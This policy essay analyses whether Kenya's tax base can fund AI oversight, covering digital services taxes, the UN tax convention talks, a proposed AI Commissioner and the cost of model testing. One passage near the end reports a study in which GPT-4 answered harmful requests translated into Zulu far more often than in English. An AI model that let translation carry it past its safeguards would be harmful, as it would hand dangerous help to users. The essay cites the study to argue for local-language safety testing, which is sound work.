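Kenya's government collected total revenue of KSh 3.2 trillion in fiscal 2025/26, or 17.2 percent of GDP, and ran a deficit of 6.8 percent of GDP, according to the National Treasury's *2026 Budget Review and Outlook Paper* (2026). Taxes alone come to about 14.4 percent of GDP, down from nearly 18 percent in 2013 and 2014 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Taxes averaged 16.1 percent of GDP across 38 African countries in 2023 (OECD, *Corporate income taxes drove up tax revenues in Africa again in 2023*, 2025).

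Corporation tax supplied 12 percent of the KSh 2.84 trillion that the Kenya Revenue Authority collected, or KSh 347 billion, and income tax on wages supplied 21 percent, or KSh 599 billion (Citizen Digital's *KRA collects record Ksh.2.84 trillion as tax revenue jumps 10.6%*). Value-added tax brings in roughly a quarter. Kenya depends on corporation tax about as much as the average OECD country does, and less than many poorer countries do.

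Few Kenyans pay tax on wages. Only 15.3 percent of Kenyan workers had formal jobs in 2025, down from 15.7 percent in 2022, and the revenue authority blamed this decline for slow growth in wage tax revenue, according to GAA, the government's advertising agency. No evidence so far links the decline to AI. But formal office jobs are the ones a company could most easily replace with an AI service, and the people who hold them are the ones who pay income tax.

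Kenya spends about a third of its tax revenue on interest, according to the World Bank's *Despite Improvements, Kenya's Fiscal Path Is Fragile Amid High Debt Vulnerabilities* (2025). The US federal government, which also has a debt problem, spends 19 percent of its revenue on interest. Interest has grown from 15 percent of Kenya's budget in 2018/19 to more than 25 percent in 2025/26 (Zawya's *Kenya walks fiscal tightrope in 37bln budget*). A new AI oversight agency would have to compete with schools, hospitals and county governments for what is left.

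### Taxing foreign digital companies

Kenya introduced a 1.5 percent digital services tax through a law passed in 2020. It then replaced this with a tax on companies that have a "significant economic presence" in the country, meaning they earn money from Kenyan users without having an office there. The new tax assumes that a tenth of a company's Kenyan turnover is profit and taxes that profit at 30 percent, which comes to 3 percent of turnover.

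The government's 2024 finance bill would have set the rate twice as high, at 6 percent, by assuming a profit of 20 percent. President William Ruto withdrew the whole bill in June 2024 after protests against its other tax increases. Dozens of people died in the protests. The 3 percent version passed that December. How much revenue a state can raise depends partly on what its citizens will accept, and Kenyans had shown that they would not accept much more.

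By August 2025 the revenue authority had collected KSh 2.3 billion from 454 foreign digital companies, largely under the old tax, according to Mwanaspoti's *KRA nets Sh2.3bn from tech giants without local units*. Annual receipts doubled to KSh 1.6 billion in 2025/26, after Parliament widened the new tax to cover business done over the internet generally. The widened tax looks broad enough to include chatbot subscriptions and businesses' paid access to AI models, which the British and French taxes mostly miss.

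The tax still raises less than 0.06 percent of what the revenue authority collects. If all the money came from the 3 percent tax, taxable sales would be about KSh 53 billion, or $410 million. Tax treaties explain part of the shortfall. Mwanaspoti's *Digital services new battleground in KRA tax treaties push* reports that older treaties let some digital companies book profits in low-tax countries even though their users are in Kenya.

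Kenya also charges 16 percent value-added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to consumers. On a $20 chatbot subscription this comes to $3.20, compared with 60 cents from the 3 percent tax. But businesses can usually reclaim value-added tax, so it raises little revenue when a company replaces an employee with AI. Someone who earns KSh 100,000 a month pays roughly KSh 20,000 in income tax. If the employer spends the KSh 100,000 on a foreign AI service instead, the government collects KSh 3,000.

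### American pressure

The US Trade Representative has listed Kenya's digital taxes among foreign trade barriers, and President Trump's threat of tariffs over digital services taxes could apply to Kenya too. Kenya could argue that its new tax is an income tax, but the US government may disregard that distinction.

The United States bought about $740 million of goods from Kenya in 2024. The $12 million tax equals about 1.7 percent of that, almost the same proportion as in Britain. Kenya is less able to resist American pressure, because its clothing factories rely on a trade preference that Congress can let lapse. India, a much larger economy, abolished its 6 percent tax on online advertising in April 2025 while trying to avoid American tariffs.

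### Why Kenya stayed out of the 2021 agreement

Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were the only members of the OECD-led group that refused to join the October 2021 agreement on taxing multinationals. Joining would have meant giving up the digital services tax, and the plan to reallocate taxing rights offered little in exchange.

In the earlier example of a company with €50 billion in revenue, countries would have shared the right to tax €2.5 billion of its profit. If 0.05 percent of the company's sales, or €25 million, were in Kenya, Kenya could have taxed €1.25 million of that profit and collected €375,000 at a 30 percent rate. Kenya's own 1.5 percent tax on those sales would have raised the same amount, and its present 3 percent tax would raise twice as much. Under the sharing arrangement, Kenya would have collected less from companies with lower profit margins than its own tax raised,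 and nothing from companies with revenue below €20 billion, which then included every specialist AI developer.

The global minimum tax, the other half of the agreement, helps Kenya only when a multinational books profit there and pays less than 15 percent tax on it. Kenya has since passed a domestic top-up tax to collect the difference. But its ordinary corporate rate is 30 percent, so the top-up applies mainly to companies with generous tax breaks.

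### What poorer countries lose

Profit shifting costs poorer countries a larger share of their revenue than it costs rich ones, because they collect less tax relative to GDP. IMF researchers Crivelli, de Mooij and Keen estimated in 2016 that it eventually costs developing countries about 1.3 percent of GDP a year and OECD members about 1 percent. That is about a tenth of tax revenue for a low-income country that collects 13 percent of GDP in tax, and about 3 percent for the average OECD country.

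The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, found a similar gap in 2020. It put losses at 5.8 percent of tax revenue in lower-income countries and 2.5 percent in richer ones, though it also counted tax lost on wealth hidden offshore. RegFollower reports that the group has more recently estimated the worldwide loss at $348 billion a year. All these figures are rough, and data on company profits are worst in the poorest countries.

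A loss of 1.3 percent of GDP would be about KSh 240 billion a year for Kenya, or 150 times what its digital tax raises. Recovering even a small part of that would add far more to the budget than any tax on AI. However, ending profit shifting would not give Kenya much of the profit from imported AI. If engineers in San Francisco build a model and the developer books its profit in California, the developer has not shifted any profit, and Kenya still has none to tax. To tax that profit, Kenya would need the right to tax companies based on where their customers are.

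### The UN tax convention

African governments are seeking that right at the United Nations, where countries are negotiating a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one of them on cross-border services. *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) describes their aim as making multinationals pay tax where they do business. Negotiators are to send the texts to the General Assembly in the second half of 2027 (United Nations, *Workstream II Co-Leads' Draft Issues Note*, 2025).

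The best account of the services protocol is *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from the International Centre for Tax and Development, a research network. Under the July 2026 draft, a country could tax a foreign company's income from automated digital services if the end users are there or the user data comes from there. It could tax the full payment at any rate up to a maximum, which the draft leaves blank. The company could instead choose to pay the ordinary corporate rate on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit.

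That choice could cost Kenya most of its tax revenue from AI. A company that is losing money would choose to be taxed on profit and might owe nothing. The draft also ignores the profits of the wider group, so a multinational could sell through a subsidiary that earns very little, like OpenAI's in Ireland. In August, Kenya objected to the phrase "reasonable allocation", arguing that multinationals would use it to assign profit to offshore countries where they hold their intellectual property.

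The main dispute is over whether to tax payments instead of profit. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and others warned of double taxation and higher prices for services. NFTC (2026), an American business group, opposes taxes on payments, however low the rate, because they don't account for a company's costs. The African Group, which represents 54 countries, replied that importing countries cannot realistically enforce anything more complicated. This argument is persuasive for Kenya, whose tax office would otherwise have to audit the worldwide costs of companies with no staff in the country. A low rate would limit the harm to companies with thin margins.

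The African Group also asked negotiators to name AI services in the protocol and to cover services with "no or minimal" human involvement, so that autonomous AI clearly qualifies. Russia supported adding AI. Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria want the protocol to cover digital services taxes explicitly. A company's home country would then have to give credit for those taxes, but they would also be subject to the maximum rate. If countries settled on a maximum of 2 percent, Kenya would have to cut its 3 percent tax for companies from the other member countries.

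The United States left the talks in February 2025. The protocol would bind only the countries that join it, so it would not require the United States to credit Kenya's tax or stop it from retaliating. But Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States and can already tax American developers under its own law. The protocol would help Kenya more with companies that sell through countries such as Ireland or Britain, if those countries joined and let the protocol override their existing treaties. Tax treaties cover about 76 percent of the services that lower-middle-income countries such as Kenya import, so a protocol that left them all in place would achieve little.

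The sixth session opened in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, and was due to end on December 10. A revised draft of the main convention, released two weeks earlier, left several of the most important questions open (Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the group updates during the talks, reports that the EU still wanted a convention that complements existing rules, while Kenya argued that existing standards should adapt to the new convention. Negotiators can adopt a protocol by simple majority, but the countries where technology companies are based could still refuse to sign it.

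### The proposed AI commissioner

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an independent AI Commissioner who could inspect premises and systems, demand information and impose fines. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) says the office would be funded by grants from the National Assembly, donations, and money it receives in the course of its work. The digest gives no budget or number of staff. The donations are a risk because the digest mentions no rule against taking them from AI companies.

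The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh for an industry of small start-ups (Ngugi (2026), *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In December the committee recommended that the Senate wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead (2026), *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Neither reason concerns a shortage of revenue.

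The committee was right that the penalties suit neither local start-ups nor foreign developers. The highest fine in Parliament's summary is KSh 5 million, about $39,000. That could close a start-up in Nairobi, but OpenAI earned that much in under a minute in spring 2026. The fine for obstructing the commissioner would be at most KSh 1 million. A fine based on turnover would do less harm to a start-up and be harder for a foreign developer to ignore.

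Kenya can meanwhile use its Data Protection Act of 2019. In August 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Nigeria went further when its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024, after a 38-month investigation of how the company handled Nigerians' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Both cases required lawyers and investigators more than people who can test a frontier model.

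### Relying on foreign tests

The table shows what different kinds of oversight would cost Kenya, at KSh 129 to the dollar and KSh 150 to the euro. The regional institute is hypothetical and has the same $10 million budget as CAISI. Kenya would pay 40 percent of it, roughly its share of the East African Community's GDP.

| Item | Amount per year | Per million shillings of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 40-person AI office at the EU's rate for external staff | KSh 0.6 billion | KSh 190 |
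| Kenya's share of a regional testing institute | KSh 0.5 billion | KSh 160 |
| An institute the size of AISI | KSh 10.4 billion | KSh 3,200 |
| For comparison, receipts from the digital tax | KSh 1.6 billion | KSh 500 |

Kenya could afford the office, and at Kenyan salaries it would cost much less. The government's AI strategy calls for at least KSh 152 billion by 2030, half of it for infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. Over five years, the office would cost about KSh 3 billion, or 2 percent of that total. But an institute like Britain's would take nearly sixty times as large a share of revenue in Kenya as in Britain. Testing frontier models is therefore the part of oversight that Kenya's small tax base makes hard to fund.

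Testing models for dangerous capabilities is also the part of oversight that Kenya can most easily borrow from other countries. If British testers find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the finding applies in Kenya too. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Britain has promised to share the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Many poorer countries similarly rely on the World Health Organization to assess medicines they could not test themselves.

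A foreign government can stop publishing the tests that other countries borrow, as the American center has done. Borrowed tests may also miss local problems. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about half of a set of harmful requests translated into Zulu, but under 1 percent of the same requests in English. Newer models are probably better, but somebody still has to check them in Swahili and Kikuyu, and testers in London have little reason to do so.

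Kenya could share that work with its neighbors through a regional regulator, since several of them also use Swahili. East African countries have assessed some medicines jointly for more than a decade, though each still decides whether to allow a drug. The same division would suit AI. One team would test models for the region, and each government would decide what its banks, hospitals and public offices may use.

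Kenya would still have to pay for people who can read a foreign test report and judge whether it applies locally. Neither London nor a regional body will investigate why an app refused a loan to a farmer in Kisumu, so Kenya would also need inspectors for local products such as lending apps, a place for people to complain, and lawyers to enforce the decisions.
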